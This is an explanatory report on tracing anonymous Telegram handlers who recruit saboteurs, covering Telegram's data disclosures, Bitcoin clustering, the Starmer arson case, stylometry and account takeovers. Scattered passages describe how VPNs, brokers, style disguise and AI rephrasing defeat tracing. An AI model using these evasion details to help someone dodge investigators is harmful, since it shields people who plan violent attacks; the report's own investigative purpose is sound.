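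| Connection addresses | The IP addresses he used, with times | Telegram, while the internet company may know which customer had each address |
| Contact history | Whom else he wrote to, and when | North22 and, for ordinary chats, Telegram |

Telegram stores ordinary chats on its servers so that users can open them from any device, according to the August 2026 text in ConductAtlas' *Telegram Privacy Policy*. It must therefore also store who takes part in each chat. The exception is secret chats, which investigators can read only on one of the two participants' phones.

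North22's contact history might be the most useful of these records, because it could lead police to his other recruits. Phone companies keep similar records of ordinary calls. Deutsche Telekom's *Transparency Report 2025* lists the time, duration and connections involved among the data the company can give the authorities. But when Marek writes to North22 in an app, his phone company can generally see only that his phone connected to the app's servers.

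### What Telegram gives the authorities

Telegram gives investigators much less data than it stores. If a valid judicial order confirms that a user is a suspect in a case involving criminal activity that violates Telegram's terms, the company reviews the request and may disclose the user's IP address and phone number.

In *Here's What Telegram Giving Data to the U.S. Government Looks Like*, Cox (2026) published one of Telegram's replies to US investigators. It concerned Mahmoud Al-Muhtadi, a Louisiana man whom US prosecutors accuse of taking part in the October 2023 attack on Israel. Telegram supplied his user ID (a number that identifies the account), a phone number, a display name, and one IP address with a date and time. Investigators had obtained a court order, but Telegram wrote that it was answering "voluntarily" and did not concede that it was subject to US jurisdiction.

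The reply contained no messages, contacts or lists of chats, and it is unclear whether investigators had asked for any, according to *What Telegram hands US investigators, per a court letter* (2026). Telegram also explained that it generally needs a phone number to look up a user's private data, which is a serious problem for police who have only a handle. A username or user ID is sometimes enough, for instance if Telegram's moderators have already acted against the account or if the company starts extra logging after an official request. Extra logging would help only if the handler kept using the account, as Privet Bot did for at least three months after Dylan Earl's arrest.

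Investigators can also lose evidence because of delays. Telegram may collect a user's IP addresses, devices and past usernames to deal with spam and abuse, but it keeps this data for 12 months at most, according to the policy text quoted by ConductAtlas. Al-Muhtadi had last logged in 11 months before Telegram replied.

### The change of September 2024

Under its earlier rule, from 2018, Telegram could disclose a user's data only when a court order confirmed that the user was a terror suspect, according to The Moscow Times' *Telegram to Turn Over Terror Suspects’ Data Under New Privacy Policy*. For years the company said it had never disclosed anything under this rule. French authorities arrested its founder, Pavel Durov, in August 2024. On 23 September Telegram extended the rule to suspects in other criminal cases, according to Schneider's *Telegram expands cooperation with authorities beyond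 the scope of terrorism* (2024). Polish police had broken up the rail network and British police had arrested Earl before this change.

Durov played down the change, saying in October 2024 that Telegram had already met almost 7,000 legal requests in India that year and nearly 200 in Brazil. The Record could not verify these figures. If they are right, the company had not been following its published rule, since so many requests can hardly all have concerned terror suspects.

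The figures for the United States and the world rose steeply afterwards. The first row below comes from 404 Media's *Telegram Confirms it Gave U.S. User Data to the Cops*. The second row is the 2024 totals, 900 requests and 2,253 users, minus the first row. The other rows come from 404 Media's *Telegram Gave Authorities Data on More than 20,000 Users*.

| Requests from | Period | Requests granted | Users affected |
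|---|---|---|---|
| United States | January to September 2024 | 14 | 108 |
| United States | October to December 2024 | 886 | 2,145 |
| United States | January to March 2025 | not reported | 1,664 |
| All countries | January to March 2024 | not reported | 5,826 |
| All countries | January to March 2025 | more than 5,000 | 22,777 |

The worldwide total for early 2025 is now well over a year old. SecurityWeek explains that Telegram publishes its figures through a bot that gives each user the numbers for their own country, so researchers have to pool the answers. The bot counts only the requests Telegram granted, so researchers can't work out how often the company refuses. The totals also don't separate sabotage from fraud or drug dealing.

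### Why a genuine record may not lead to the handler

If Telegram gave police North22's phone number, officers would next ask the phone company whose it was. Deutsche Telekom can supply a subscriber's name, address and date of birth, but the subscriber may not be the handler. If a handler used one of the SIM cards that Yaroslav B. registered in the Polish rail case, the subscriber's name would lead police to another recruit. A number may also belong to a business that rents numbers out and knows little about its customers.

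The number can even suggest the wrong country. Al-Muhtadi lived in Louisiana, but the number on his Telegram account began with Egypt's country code.

Connection addresses have a similar weakness. Police need the network's operator to tell them which customer was using an IP address at the time. A Russian operator is unlikely to do this for Polish detectives investigating Russian sabotage. The address may also belong to a virtual private network (VPN), which relays its customers' traffic so that Telegram receives the VPN's address instead of theirs. Police would then have to ask the VPN company, which may be in a third country and may have kept no records.

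### What a cryptocurrency ledger shows

Police can read Bitcoin's public ledger without asking anyone. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) describes how each transaction uses up money from earlier transactions and assigns it to new addresses. This is rather like paying with banknotes of any value. If the payer's notes add up to more than the price, the rest comes back as change, often to a new address.

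One person can create any number of addresses and control them all with a single key, according to *Shedding Light on Complex Bitcoin Mixer Transactions* (2026). Investigators therefore try to work out which addresses have the same owner. Researchers introduced two rules of thumb for this in 2013, according to *Extending Blockchain Untraceability with Plausible Deniability* (2026). Under the co-spending rule, investigators assume that one person controls all the addresses that pay into a transaction. Under the change rule, they assume that the address receiving the change belongs to the payer.

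Both assumptions can be wrong, for instance when unrelated people combine their payments in one transaction. One such mistake can join two large, unrelated groups of addresses, a problem that *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) calls "cluster collapse". A group of addresses is therefore a lead rather than proof of ownership. Ethereum, another large cryptocurrency network, has no equivalent standard rule, so investigators there mostly trace payments from one address to the next.

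Even a correct grouping contains no names. Those usually come from an exchange, a business that trades cryptocurrency for ordinary money and is supposed to check its customers' identities under "know your customer" rules. The Insider's *Russian court sentences IT specialist to 13 years* (2026) reports on a man who sent cryptocurrency to an account that a blogger had published to raise money for Ukraine's armed forces. The account was public, but the Russian authorities got the sender's data from an exchange. A handler who has paid a recruit is in the same position as the sender, because investigators know where the money went and want to know who sent it.

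### Following $2,000 from North22 to Marek

Suppose North22 owes Marek $2,000 for burning the vans. He has bitcoin worth $1,500 at address A and $900 at address B, and he spends both. Marek receives $2,000 at his own address, and the remaining $400, less a small fee, goes to a new address, C.

Marek's phone connects these transactions to a fire because it contains his wallet address and the message in which North22 told him the money was on its way. The ledger alone would not show that connection. Under the co-spending rule, A and B have one owner, and under the change rule, C belongs to the same person, so police who started with one payment now have three addresses to investigate.

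| Step | Who might know a name | Whose name |
|---|---|---|
| Someone buys bitcoin on an exchange and sends $1,500 of it to A | The exchange | The account holder, who could be North22, a middleman or someone who lent out his account |
| Someone gives cash to a broker, who sends $900 in bitcoin to B | The broker, if he asked | The person who brought the cash |
| North22 pays Marek from A and B | Nobody, from the ledger alone | None |
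| North22 spends the $400 at C | The shop or exchange that receives it | North22, or whoever buys things for him |
| Marek changes his $2,000 into cash | The exchange or cash desk, if it checks documents | Marek |

Police already have Marek's name. His cash withdrawal could have led them to him if they had found the payment before arresting him, but now they need a name from one of the other steps. If an exchange keeps many customers' money together, the ledger shows only that one of them made a withdrawal, and investigators have to ask the exchange which one.

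Cash desks are harder to investigate. RUSI reports that many require little or no identification, and that investigators have to visit each one to record its wallet address, which the operator can change in moments.

The grouping could also mislead police. If North22 had asked a broker to pay Marek, all three addresses might belong to the broker. Detectives would then be tracing his other customers' money.

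### Payments that led to a middleman

RUSI describes a case in which three saboteurs in Europe each received about $1,000 in Tether (USDT), a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, from the same wallet. The payments linked the three men whether or not they knew each other. Analysts traced the money to one source, probably a broker in Ukraine who exchanged cash for cryptocurrency. The broker may not have known what his client was paying for. RUSI heard about the case from someone in the tracing industry and gives no names, so outsiders can't check it against a court file.

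A better-documented link comes from the case of the Bulgarians who spied for Russia under Jan Marsalek. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) had been investigating a money-laundering network called Smart, which collected money in one country and made the same value available in another, often by swapping cryptocurrency for cash. *Operation Destabilise*, an NCA announcement from December 2024, states that Russia used Smart to fund espionage from late 2022 to summer 2023.

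A year later, in *Operation Destabilise* (2025), the National Crime Agency was more specific but slightly more cautious about the Bulgarians. It reported that people associated with Russian intelligence had attempted to use Smart to fund the group, led by Orlin Roussev. It named Ekaterina Zhdanova as the head of Smart and said she was in pre-trial detention in France.

The NCA identified a middleman, but it has not explained how it connected her network to Roussev's group. It may have started with the launderers, who also worked for drug gangs and cybercriminals, rather than with the spies' wallets. Although the network moved money by cryptocurrency, it also needed couriers to collect cash in at least 28 British towns and cities, and police could follow and question them. The operation had led to 128 arrests by November 2025.

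### Where Laken Pavan's payments stopped

In May 2024, Laken Pavan, a 17-year-old Canadian who was drunk and frightened, asked the receptionist of his Warsaw hotel to call the police. He confessed to working for the FSB and gave Polish investigators almost everything he had. *The Bitcoin trail revealing how Russia pressured a teen to spy* (Saito, Koper and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 1,400 pages of court documents, including over 300 messages between Pavan and his handler.

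Pavan told prosecutors that FSB officers had questioned and threatened him in Russian-occupied Donetsk and then introduced him in person to the handler, a man of about thirty or older whom he knew only as "Slon", Russian for "elephant". Slon later sent him bitcoin worth more than $500 from two wallets.

Two tracing firms followed the payments for Reuters. Slon's wallets had received similar amounts from two intermediary wallets, which had received money from a single large one. That wallet, set up in June 2022, had processed about $600 million. Reuters could not find out who owned it or the intermediaries. One of the firms thought a custodial service and a major mining pool had funded it. Members of a mining pool create new bitcoin together and share the proceeds. RUSI points out that it is hard to tell which members supplied the money because a pool combines thousands of contributors.

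Pavan's pay was roughly a millionth of what had passed through the large wallet. The wallet probably belonged to a business with many customers or to an organisation much bigger than one handler's unit, but its size doesn't show which. One firm also noticed that transfers from the connected wallets took place during Moscow business hours. This is weak evidence of location, because Kyiv and Moscow are on the same time in summer.

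The case against the FSB depends much more on what Pavan experienced in Donetsk than on the bitcoin. Ago Ambur, a former head of Estonia's Cybercrime Bureau, told Saito and colleagues that the wallets and transaction patterns were not enough to show that Russian services were behind them. He compared such evidence to a knife at a crime scene that is the type an enemy uses but has no fingerprints. Pavan pleaded guilty and received 20 months in prison, a sentence that took his cooperation into account.

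In a South Korean case, payments also failed to reveal the handler, even though they were much larger and the recruit understood cryptocurrency. A man named Lee, who ran a cryptocurrency exchange, recruited an army captain in 2021 on instructions from a Telegram contact called "Boris". Investigators said Lee had received the equivalent of about $550,000, according to DW's *S. Korea arrests businessman, army captain on spying charges*. South Korea's Supreme Court upheld his four-year sentence, but The Asia Business Daily still described the person who paid him only as someone "believed to be a North Korean hacker".

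## Identifying an anonymous handler from language, timing and mistakes

What a handler writes and posts can reveal his identity even when his account records and payments do not. Journalists and campaigners made extensive use of this kind of evidence in investigating "EL", the handler who hired Roman Lavrynovych to burn a car and the front doors of two houses in north London in May 2025. Lavrynovych knew almost nothing about EL, and the court did not need to find out more to try him. On the day of the verdict, the BBC suggested a name for EL but could not be sure it was right.

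### From leaflets to arson

Lavrynovych, a Ukrainian construction worker in London, posted more than a hundred requests for work in Telegram groups between August 2024 and May 2025, according to *Russian Sabotage Network Behind Arson Attacks on British Prime Minister Starmer’s Home*, Militarnyi's summary of a Financial Times investigation. He wanted "a job, any job". *The Starmer arson plot* (Davis, 2026), written for the British anti-far-right group Hope Not Hate, reports that EL was advertising in the same groups and offered £500 for printing and putting up 40 leaflets. This rate of £12.50 a leaflet was high enough that it might have made someone less desperate for work suspicious.

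The posters advertised Direct Action, supposedly a British far-right movement. Lavrynovych sent EL photos of them as proof of work, and the photos then appeared on Direct Action's Telegram channel as evidence of support. Another poster was made to look as if it came from Hindus. EL had it put up in Southall, where many Hindus, Sikhs and Muslims live, and then shared pictures of it in Muslim Facebook groups under the name "Al Saddam".

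The jobs got more serious over about seven months. Lavrynovych admitted in court that he had sprayed anti-Islamic graffiti at least twice, according to Charter 97's *The Arson Attack On The British Prime Minister’s Family Home Was Orchestrated* (2026). He also sprayed vehicles with black paint. When an online acquaintance warned him that there must be a catch, he answered, "It's england, no one cares," according to The Moscow Times' *‘You Attacked the Home of a Very High-Ranking Individual in Britain’* (2026). The article, whose author watched the trial, also reports an offer of £2,000 for burning the car.

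Lavrynovych testified that the offer was £3,000 in cryptocurrency and that he turned it down at first. He said EL then claimed to know where he lived and told him it "might be dangerous" to refuse, Vibe 107.6 reported. The judge, Mr Justice Garnham, seems to have given this claim little weight. In the Central Criminal Court's *Sentencing Remarks* (2026), he called Lavrynovych "easily bought" and mentioned no threats.

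On 8 May Lavrynovych set fire to a Toyota that had once belonged to Keir Starmer. He handed his phone to a helper, Petro Pochynok, who filmed for two seconds, realised what was happening and ran away. EL sent Lavrynovych back the next day to film more, but the car had gone, and EL paid him nothing. On 11 May he set fire to the door of a house in Islington, where the occupant had to escape onto the roof. The following night he set fire to the door of Starmer's house while the prime minister's sister-in-law and her family were upstairs.

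EL cared about publicity at least as much as damage. After one fire, he complained that there was "not a single article" about it. He promised to pay Lavrynovych once the news came out, but the money never arrived. He also told him to get rid of his phone, clothes and shoes, leave London, and write again a week later using the phrase "scarlet sunset". UNITED24 Media's *Russian Cyber Network “NoName” Orchestrated Arson Attacks Against UK Prime Minister* reports that Lavrynovych was to send the word "Geran" if the police detained him, and EL would send a lawyer. Detectives had already linked Lavrynovych to the fires through camera footage, and they arrested him at home on 13 May, within hours of his last exchange with EL.

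He could not have told police who EL was, because the two had never met. He had not asked whose property he was burning or why. In his police interview he said he had never heard of Starmer, according to MCAC's *Man accused of Starmer arson attacks did not know he was PM*. EL told him only after the last fire that he had attacked the home of someone important. The Metropolitan Police's *Two men convicted of conspiracy to commit arson* (2026) states that detectives also found messages between EL and a second recruit, Stanislav Carpiuc. Carpiuc had found Pochynok and was trying to collect the money. Police therefore had two suspects who had written to EL directly, but they still did not know EL's name.

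### A trial that left EL out

Prosecutors charged the three men with conspiracy to commit arson, and Lavrynovych also with setting fire to the two houses. A jury can decide such charges without knowing who ordered the fires. Holden reported for Reuters that the prosecutor, Duncan Atkinson, told jurors it was "no part of your considerations" to decide who EL was or what his reasons were. According to the CPS's *Two men convicted of arson attacks on north London properties* (2026), the case did not depend on a political motive or on whether the defendants knew of the link to the prime minister.

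Prosecutors could have brought charges under the National Security Act, as they had against Dylan Earl, but they would have had to meet the Act's foreign power condition, which depends partly on what the defendant knew. Earl had boasted about Wagner, whereas Lavrynovych had asked no questions, so his messages would have been much less useful for proving what he knew. Garnham told the jury not to speculate about EL, "a man or group about whom we know very little" (Burrows, 2026, *A man who set fire to homes linked to Starmer*, Associated Press). James Scobie, who defended Lavrynovych, called EL "the devil in the background" and said it must be frustrating that nobody had looked into him.

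On 15 June 2026 the jury convicted Lavrynovych and Carpiuc of the conspiracy and cleared Pochynok. It also convicted Lavrynovych of two counts of arson that recklessly endangered life. It acquitted him of intending to endanger life, according to Garden Court Chambers' *James Scobie KC* (2026). Four days later Garnham sentenced Lavrynovych to seven years and Carpiuc, who had been promised no more than £100, to two. He found that Pochynok had not known what he would be helping with.

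Two police accounts of EL sound different but are compatible. Helen Flanagan, who heads counter-terrorism policing in London, said there was no evidence that the plot was state-backed. Her officers never discovered EL's motive or whom he worked for, according to CFJC Today. Dominic Murphy, who oversaw the early investigation before he retired, told Burrows that EL was "likely to be in Russia" and that his methods closely resembled those of Russian intelligence. Flanagan meant evidence gathered for a court, whereas Murphy was judging where EL probably was and what the plot looked like. Murphy also said that jurors sometimes can't see intelligence because it would reveal how the authorities obtained it.

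### The mistakes in Direct Action's posts

Outsiders had started investigating EL's operation three months before the fires, without knowing that EL existed. In February 2025, *A Russia-linked Telegram network is inciting terrorism and is behind hate crimes* (Davis, 2025) described Direct Action, a group of Telegram channels that had appeared after the anti-immigrant riots of summer 2024. The channels offered money for burning police cars and £100 in cryptocurrency for the best graffiti on a mosque.

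The poster photos on Lavrynovych's phone later connected EL to these channels. The connection was useful whether or not Lavrynovych understood it, and Tell MAMA, a British organisation that monitors anti-Muslim hatred, found no evidence that he had ever opened the Direct Action channel. The photos made everything the channels had posted possible evidence about EL, though other people may have worked on the channels with him.

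Direct Action wrote "2500£" and "4.000£", while people in Britain put the pound sign first. This suggests only that the writer learned to write prices elsewhere, since many Europeans put the sign last. The full stop in "4.000" points slightly away from Russia, where people usually separate thousands with a space. Tell MAMA's *The Risk of Foreign Influence on the UK Far-Right and Anti-Muslim Hate* (2026) lists other slips, such as the hashtags "#Glassgow" and "#UnitedKingdoom". It also found videos of burning police cars marked "polcie" and "policee", but image generators often garble lettering, so those errors are evidence of AI use rather than nationality.

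In late January 2025, a paragraph in one of the English posts began with the letter в. Davis thought this unlikely unless the author had translated the text from a language written in Cyrillic or had a Cyrillic keyboard on his phone. The letter doesn't identify the language, because Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian all use Cyrillic. EL's messages to Lavrynovych don't narrow it to one language either, because EL wrote them in both Russian and Ukrainian.

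About a week before the stray letter appeared, the channel shared a screenshot from X in which the account's language was set to Russian and its clock to GMT+3. Someone deleted the post soon afterwards, but users had already forwarded it to other chats. Moscow uses GMT+3 all year, as do Belarus and parts of the Middle East and Africa. Kyiv uses it only in summer, so in January the clock helps to distinguish Russia from Ukraine, which the letter в cannot do. But a traveller can leave a clock on home time, and the screenshot might have come from someone else's phone.

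Direct Action's operators had bought old X accounts to promote it. By June 2026 somebody had removed the name "Direct Action" from one of them and deleted many of its posts. Tell MAMA reports that X's new location feature showed the account had connected through the Russian version of the Android app, with a VPN that made it appear to be in France, but warns that the feature has flaws. The account might have changed hands again by then, but a new owner would have had less reason to hide its past.

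### Combining the clues

Investigators can use likelihood ratios to work out how much such clues should change their minds. The likelihood ratio of a clue is the probability of seeing it if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Suppose that half of all channels run from Russia would eventually reveal a clock set to Moscow time, and that one in ten other channels would. The ratio is 0.5/0.1, or 5. An investigator who sees such a clock therefore multiplies his earlier odds that the channel is run from Russia by 5.

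**Illustration 3: what two clues add.** The numbers are invented. An investigator starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a channel is run from Russia, which is a probability of 20%. He then finds a Moscow clock, with a ratio of 5, and a payment through a Russian exchange, with a ratio of 3 (30% of Russian-run channels and 10% of others). If the clues are independent, the new odds are

1/4 × 5 × 3 = 15/4,

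or 15 to 4, which is a probability of 15/19, about 79%.

Now suppose the second clue only follows from the first, as when a Russian-language menu and a clock set to Russian time come from the same phone settings. Once the investigator has the first clue, the second adds nothing, so its ratio drops to 1 and the odds are 5 to 4.

Planted clues can weaken the evidence even more. Suppose that one in twenty of the channels not run from Russia belongs to someone who plants both clues to frame Russia. The other nineteen would each show both only by chance, with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. About 6% of all non-Russian channels would then show both clues, compared with 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%, of the Russian ones, so the combined ratio would be about 2.5 instead of 15.

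| Assumption | Combined ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clues are independent | 15 | 15 to 4 | 79% |
| The second clue only repeats the first | 5 | 5 to 4 | 56% |
| One in twenty non-Russian channels plants both | about 2.5 | about 2.5 to 4 | 39% |

A few forgers are enough to do this because a forger leaves both clues at once, which chance rarely does.

In Direct Action's case, the clumsy English, the letter в and the Russian menu are nearly a single clue, since a Russian speaker in Riga or London could have left all three. The clock and the app give some indication of location. The payments are a separate source of evidence. According to UNITED24 Media, the Financial Times found that Lavrynovych's wallet had earlier received payments from Garantex, a Moscow-based cryptocurrency exchange under US sanctions.

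To plant all this, someone would have had to run the channels for months, arrange the payments, pay for posters in London, and delete the screenshot in the hope that a stranger had already copied it. That is possible, and the war gives people a motive to frame Russia, but it would be a lot of work for clues that might have gone unnoticed. The conclusion that EL's operation was run from Russia is therefore strong, though no court has tested it.

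### Whether EL served the Russian state

The evidence that EL was in Moscow is stronger than the evidence that he served the state. A man in Moscow could be an intelligence officer, a contractor, or a nationalist with a phone and some cryptocurrency.

The handler's other activities make it hard to believe that he was a sincere extremist. Davis found that the handler posted a message in Arabic in August 2024, under the name "Takbir Foundation", offering to fund jihad in England. The same name appeared in the logo of the "Al Saddam" Facebook account. A few weeks later he was paying for far-right posters. In April 2025 he offered $1,000, and Russian citizenship or passage to Europe, to anyone in Ukraine who burned a conscription office. Earlier account names are useful because a handler may have posed as someone quite different to another audience.

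Someone who encourages jihadists, British racists and Ukrainian arsonists at the same time probably wants disorder. That would suit Moscow, but a freelance troublemaker could want it too. EL's promise of citizenship is poor evidence that the state backed him, because anyone can make such a promise, and he also promised Lavrynovych money.

The Financial Times looked for links between Direct Action and other Telegram channels. Direct Action's logo differed only in colour from that of "Molodost Diversanta" (roughly "Saboteur's Youth"), a closed Russian-language channel that gave instructions for recruiting Ukrainians in western Europe. Accounts linked to that channel dealt directly with the administrators of NoName057(16), a pro-Kremlin hacker group. According to Charter 97, the US cybersecurity agency CISA says that NoName grew out of a covert project at a Kremlin-backed IT organisation, but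 that some members have no direct ties to the government.

In this account, EL is linked to the state through two channels and a loose group of hackers, and each connection could exist without anyone giving an order. Mark Galeotti, a specialist on Russian security, told the newspaper that most such groups do not act on behalf of the authorities and that many members consider themselves patriots. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said Russian hackers and criminals are mostly free to do as they like if they don't harm Russian interests, as quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *Russian sabotage network linked to arson attacks on UK Prime Minister's properties* (2026).

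Outside analysts disagree about how much Direct Action's scale reveals about who ran it. In The National (2025), the analyst Hadley called it "almost certainly" inauthentic and probably the work of a state, asking who else would have the technical infrastructure. He also said nothing directly proved a link to Russia. His infrastructure argument seems weak, because Direct Action used Telegram channels, bought social media accounts and AI-generated pictures, all of which a few determined people could afford, and its YouTube account only ever had one subscriber. Tell MAMA thought Direct Action's connections suggested a clandestine operation rather than a state-backed one.

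The choice of targets is better evidence. EL knew the street where Starmer's former car was parked and an address Starmer had left long ago, and the fires took place around the time Starmer visited Kyiv with other European leaders. This suggests research and a political purpose, though a patient amateur could have managed it. EL very probably acted in what he took to be the interests of the Russian state, but nobody has published evidence that an official told him to.

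### Evgeny Lyukshin

The claim that EL was Evgeny Lyukshin, a 23-year-old Russian, is the weakest of the three because most of the clues fit many people.

The Telegram user "Kaizeir" first attracted attention because he had posted several times in Direct Action's chat and had also taken part in a propaganda channel. The channel was one of seven that Hope Not Hate traced to Rybar, a pro-government Russian media outlet under British and US sanctions. Davis identified Kaizeir as Lyukshin, who appears to have a post at the Russian foreign ministry. Lyukshin had studied at MGIMO, the Moscow university that trains diplomats, and a photo from December 2024 shows him with the graduates of a course that Rybar taught on "information influence".

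EL's account was also in chats linked to Rybar or the Wagner group, according to The Insider's *“Young Russian diplomat” behind the 2025 arson attacks on UK Prime Minister*, which draws on the BBC's reporting. But people interested in Russian propaganda gather in the same chats, and Kaizeir would have left much the same traces if he was only an enthusiastic reader of Direct Action. Davis also found no provable connection between Rybar and Direct Action, although both held paid competitions for readers who put up stickers or graffiti, and both collected the photos through a Telegram bot.

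A more specific clue is EL's boast in some messages that he could get NATO and CIA files through a father who had once worked in Europe. Lyukshin's father had worked at the Russian embassies in Switzerland and Denmark. The Insider adds that father and son are registered in a Moscow building where Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, housed its staff.

If EL was telling the truth about his father, the boast rules out most Russians but far fewer MGIMO graduates, because diplomats' sons often study there. Anyone who already suspected Lyukshin because of his chats and training should therefore give the boast a lower ratio than they would for a Russian picked at random. EL may also have made it up, since he posed as an Islamist charity one month and a British nationalist the next.

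The BBC presented Lyukshin as the likely answer but admitted, "We do not know for sure if Evgeny Lyukshin is EL." Notes on the Empire, in a hostile critique titled *The BBC who cried 'Russia!'*, complained that this sentence came some 75 paragraphs after the BBC had named him, and called the case a chain of inferences. That description is fair, though the inferences could still be correct. Some outlets dropped the doubt when they repeated the story. The Insider wrote that Lyukshin had recruited Lavrynovych, while the Ukrainian outlet NV wrote that EL "may be" Lyukshin. Davis, who worked with the BBC, thinks the person who ran the account may never be publicly identified.

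Lyukshin had not answered The Insider's questions by the time it published. The Russian embassy told the BBC that it rejected any suggestion that Russia or its diplomats had a part in "unlawful activities", according to The Week's *How Starmer arson attacks became a nexus for misinformation*. The embassy would presumably have denied this whoever EL was, so the denial is hardly evidence either way.

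The two big investigations also connect EL to different circles. The Financial Times linked EL to NoName's hackers, and the BBC to a young man from a diplomatic family who had trained in propaganda. One person could belong to both circles, but the agreement between the two investigations supports only the claim that the account was run from Russia. It doesn't strengthen the case against Lyukshin, for which investigators would need something like a device, a login record or a witness who had seen him use the account.

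### Whether writing style could identify him

Investigators could also use stylometry to compare EL's messages with Kaizeir's. Stylometry measures writing habits such as the choice of small words, punctuation and recurring spelling mistakes. How well it works depends on how much text there is and how many people might have written it.

*On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification*, a 2012 paper by Arvind Narayanan and colleagues, tested whether software could work out which of 100,000 bloggers had written anonymous blog posts. Its first guess was right in just over 20% of cases, compared with one in 100,000 for random guessing. When the software was allowed to give no answer, more than 80% of its guesses were right, but it identified only about half as many authors. However, bloggers write at length in their own voice, and most were not trying to hide who they were.

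More recent methods rely less on style and more on what people reveal about themselves. Simon Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used language models to pick out personal details from pseudonymous accounts and search for the same person elsewhere. In their best result, they found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches they proposed were correct. A remark about a father who worked in Europe is the kind of detail such a system uses. It would also treat an invented father as real unless something else contradicted the remark.

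Writing style is quite easy to disguise. For *Adversarial Stylometry* (2012), Michael Brennan, Sadia Afroz and Rachel Greenstadt asked people with no training to hide their style, and the identification methods they tested did no better than random guessing. When the volunteers imitated another writer, they fooled the software up to 67% of the time, so a handler can also use style to point investigators to someone else. Machine translation did not hide a text's author well, but the study tested the translation software of the time, and current language models rephrase much more freely.

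AI rewriting removes more of an author's style. In *A Ship of Theseus*, Nafis Irtiza Tripto and colleagues had language models paraphrase texts repeatedly, and software became worse at recognising the original source with each round. Direct Action's English posts were partly translated and partly AI-generated, so they are a poor sample of anyone's style, even though mistakes in the translation pointed to Russia. EL's Russian messages to Lavrynovych would be a much better sample if he wrote them himself.

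Even a good match would need other evidence to support it. If a test wrongly matches one writer in a hundred, and 5,000 young Russians use the same propaganda chats, it would wrongly match about 50 of them to EL.

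## Keeping the handler talking through an arrested recruit's account

When investigators have too little of a handler's writing to compare with anyone else's, they can sometimes get him to write more through an account takeover. They use an arrested recruit's account to continue the conversation with the handler, who believes he is still writing to the recruit.

### Writing as Marek

Suppose police arrest Marek, the invented van arsonist, while North22 is waiting to hear from him. They can read the old messages on his phone, but these contain only what North22 has already chosen to write. To ask new questions, a detective could open a new account and pose as another jobless 20-year-old, much as the journalists did with "Valeri Ivanov", but North22 would have little reason to trust her. He has more reason to trust Marek, who has already burned a row of vans for him, so she could take over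 Marek's account and write as him instead.

Marek could also agree to help and write the messages himself while the detective watches. He would sound like himself, and he could answer a voice call, which she could not. But she would have to trust him not to slip in a warning.

Police can get a similar conversation without arresting anybody if someone reports a recruiter's approach and agrees to keep replying. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, runs a chatbot for reporting such approaches, which had received 5,000 reports by April 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “Bust FSB agent” chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts*. It may be easier to keep the handler talking in these cases because there is no arrest for him to notice.

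### What the handler might reveal

The most useful result is often a new task, because police can then protect the target. If North22 sends Marek to collect materials from a hiding place, officers can watch who visits it. If he tells Marek to work with someone, officers learn about another recruit. If he pays Marek again, they can trace that transaction too, perhaps from a wallet that North22 has used less carefully.

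More messages also provide more clues in the handler's language and timing, and the detective can choose when to write and see how quickly the handler answers. If Telegram is doing any extra logging, it can keep recording the handler's activity while he stays on the same account.

### How long the handler keeps writing

Police may have only hours before the handler becomes suspicious. He will wonder why if the usual photo or video of an attack does not arrive, so police who have prevented the attack must invent an excuse or fake the result. Other recruits may also warn him, as "Barbados" warned Artur M. in the Polish rail case, or he may read about the arrest in the news.

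The handler may sometimes witness the arrest. In June 2026, officers of the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU, or SSU in English) arrested a man in Kharkiv who was supposed to make 12 kg of explosives for two bombs. He was on a video call at the time with a Russian intelligence officer who was explaining how to build the bombs, according to the service's *SSU detains FSB agent who manufactured 12 kg of explosives*. The officers would have found it very hard to take over that conversation unnoticed.

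"EL", the handler in the Starmer arson case, had prepared for an arrest by giving Roman Lavrynovych two code phrases, one for resuming contact after a week and one for reporting that police had detained him. A detective messaging EL from Lavrynovych's account would have needed to know both. She would have had a week before EL expected a message, but the arrest was in the news the same day.

Other handlers have been much less alert. A Russian student, Ivan, pretended to cooperate with the FSB and fled to Spain in early 2025. Five months later one of his handlers was still complaining that he never picked up the phone, according to Hvylya's *Russian student fakes loyalty to FSB handlers, then flees to Spain*. It took the officers months more to realise he had left the country.

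An arrest doesn't always end contact with the handler. A court in Kyiv placed a 17-year-old under house arrest on suspicion of burning soldiers' cars. He then wrote to his FSB handler that he was ready for more work, and officers detained him again as he prepared to blow up a recruitment centre building, according to the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU prevents another terrorist attack in Kyiv*. In the Poltava region, officers detained two members of a spy cell in November 2024 and a third went into hiding. Her handler later signalled to her to carry on, according to the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU detains FSB agent preparing new russian strikes on Poltava region*. Ukrainian News' *Detained FSB agent wanted to escape from custody* reported that one detained agent asked his handler to attack the detention centre so that he could escape.

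These handlers may not have known about the arrests, or may not have cared. A handler who sees recruits as disposable loses little by sending a job to a teenager the police might be controlling. He also has no reason to tell that teenager anything about himself.

### Captured radios in the Second World War

Intelligence services did the same with captured radio operators. On 6 March 1942, in The Hague, the Germans arrested Huub Lauwers, a Dutch agent of the British sabotage organisation SOE, and had him keep sending messages to London under their control. Lauwers agreed because he expected SOE to notice that his security check, a deliberate mistake in an agreed place, was missing.

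London received the messages without the check and kept replying. It told the Germans when and where more agents would land, and they captured more than fifty agents and later killed most of them. The Germans called the operation *Englandspiel*, the England game. Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, later wrote that he had become suspicious because the Dutch operators never made the coding mistakes expected of frightened people. The deception failed only after two captured agents escaped in August 1943.

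Britain did much the same to Germany through the Double-Cross system. MI5, the British security service, caught Wulf Schmidt soon after he parachuted into England in September 1940 and had him send messages to Hamburg until the end of the war. In 1941 the Germans arranged for a Japanese naval attaché to hand him money on a London bus, which showed MI5 how they were paying an agent.

In both operations the captors already knew which organisation was on the other end of the radio. They learned about plans, people and payments, and could feed the enemy false information. The operations therefore offer little evidence about whether a takeover can identify an unknown handler. They do suggest that a handler will overlook warning signs when he wants his agent to be genuine. A Telegram recruiter who has to report results to a superior may want that just as much as the officers in London did.

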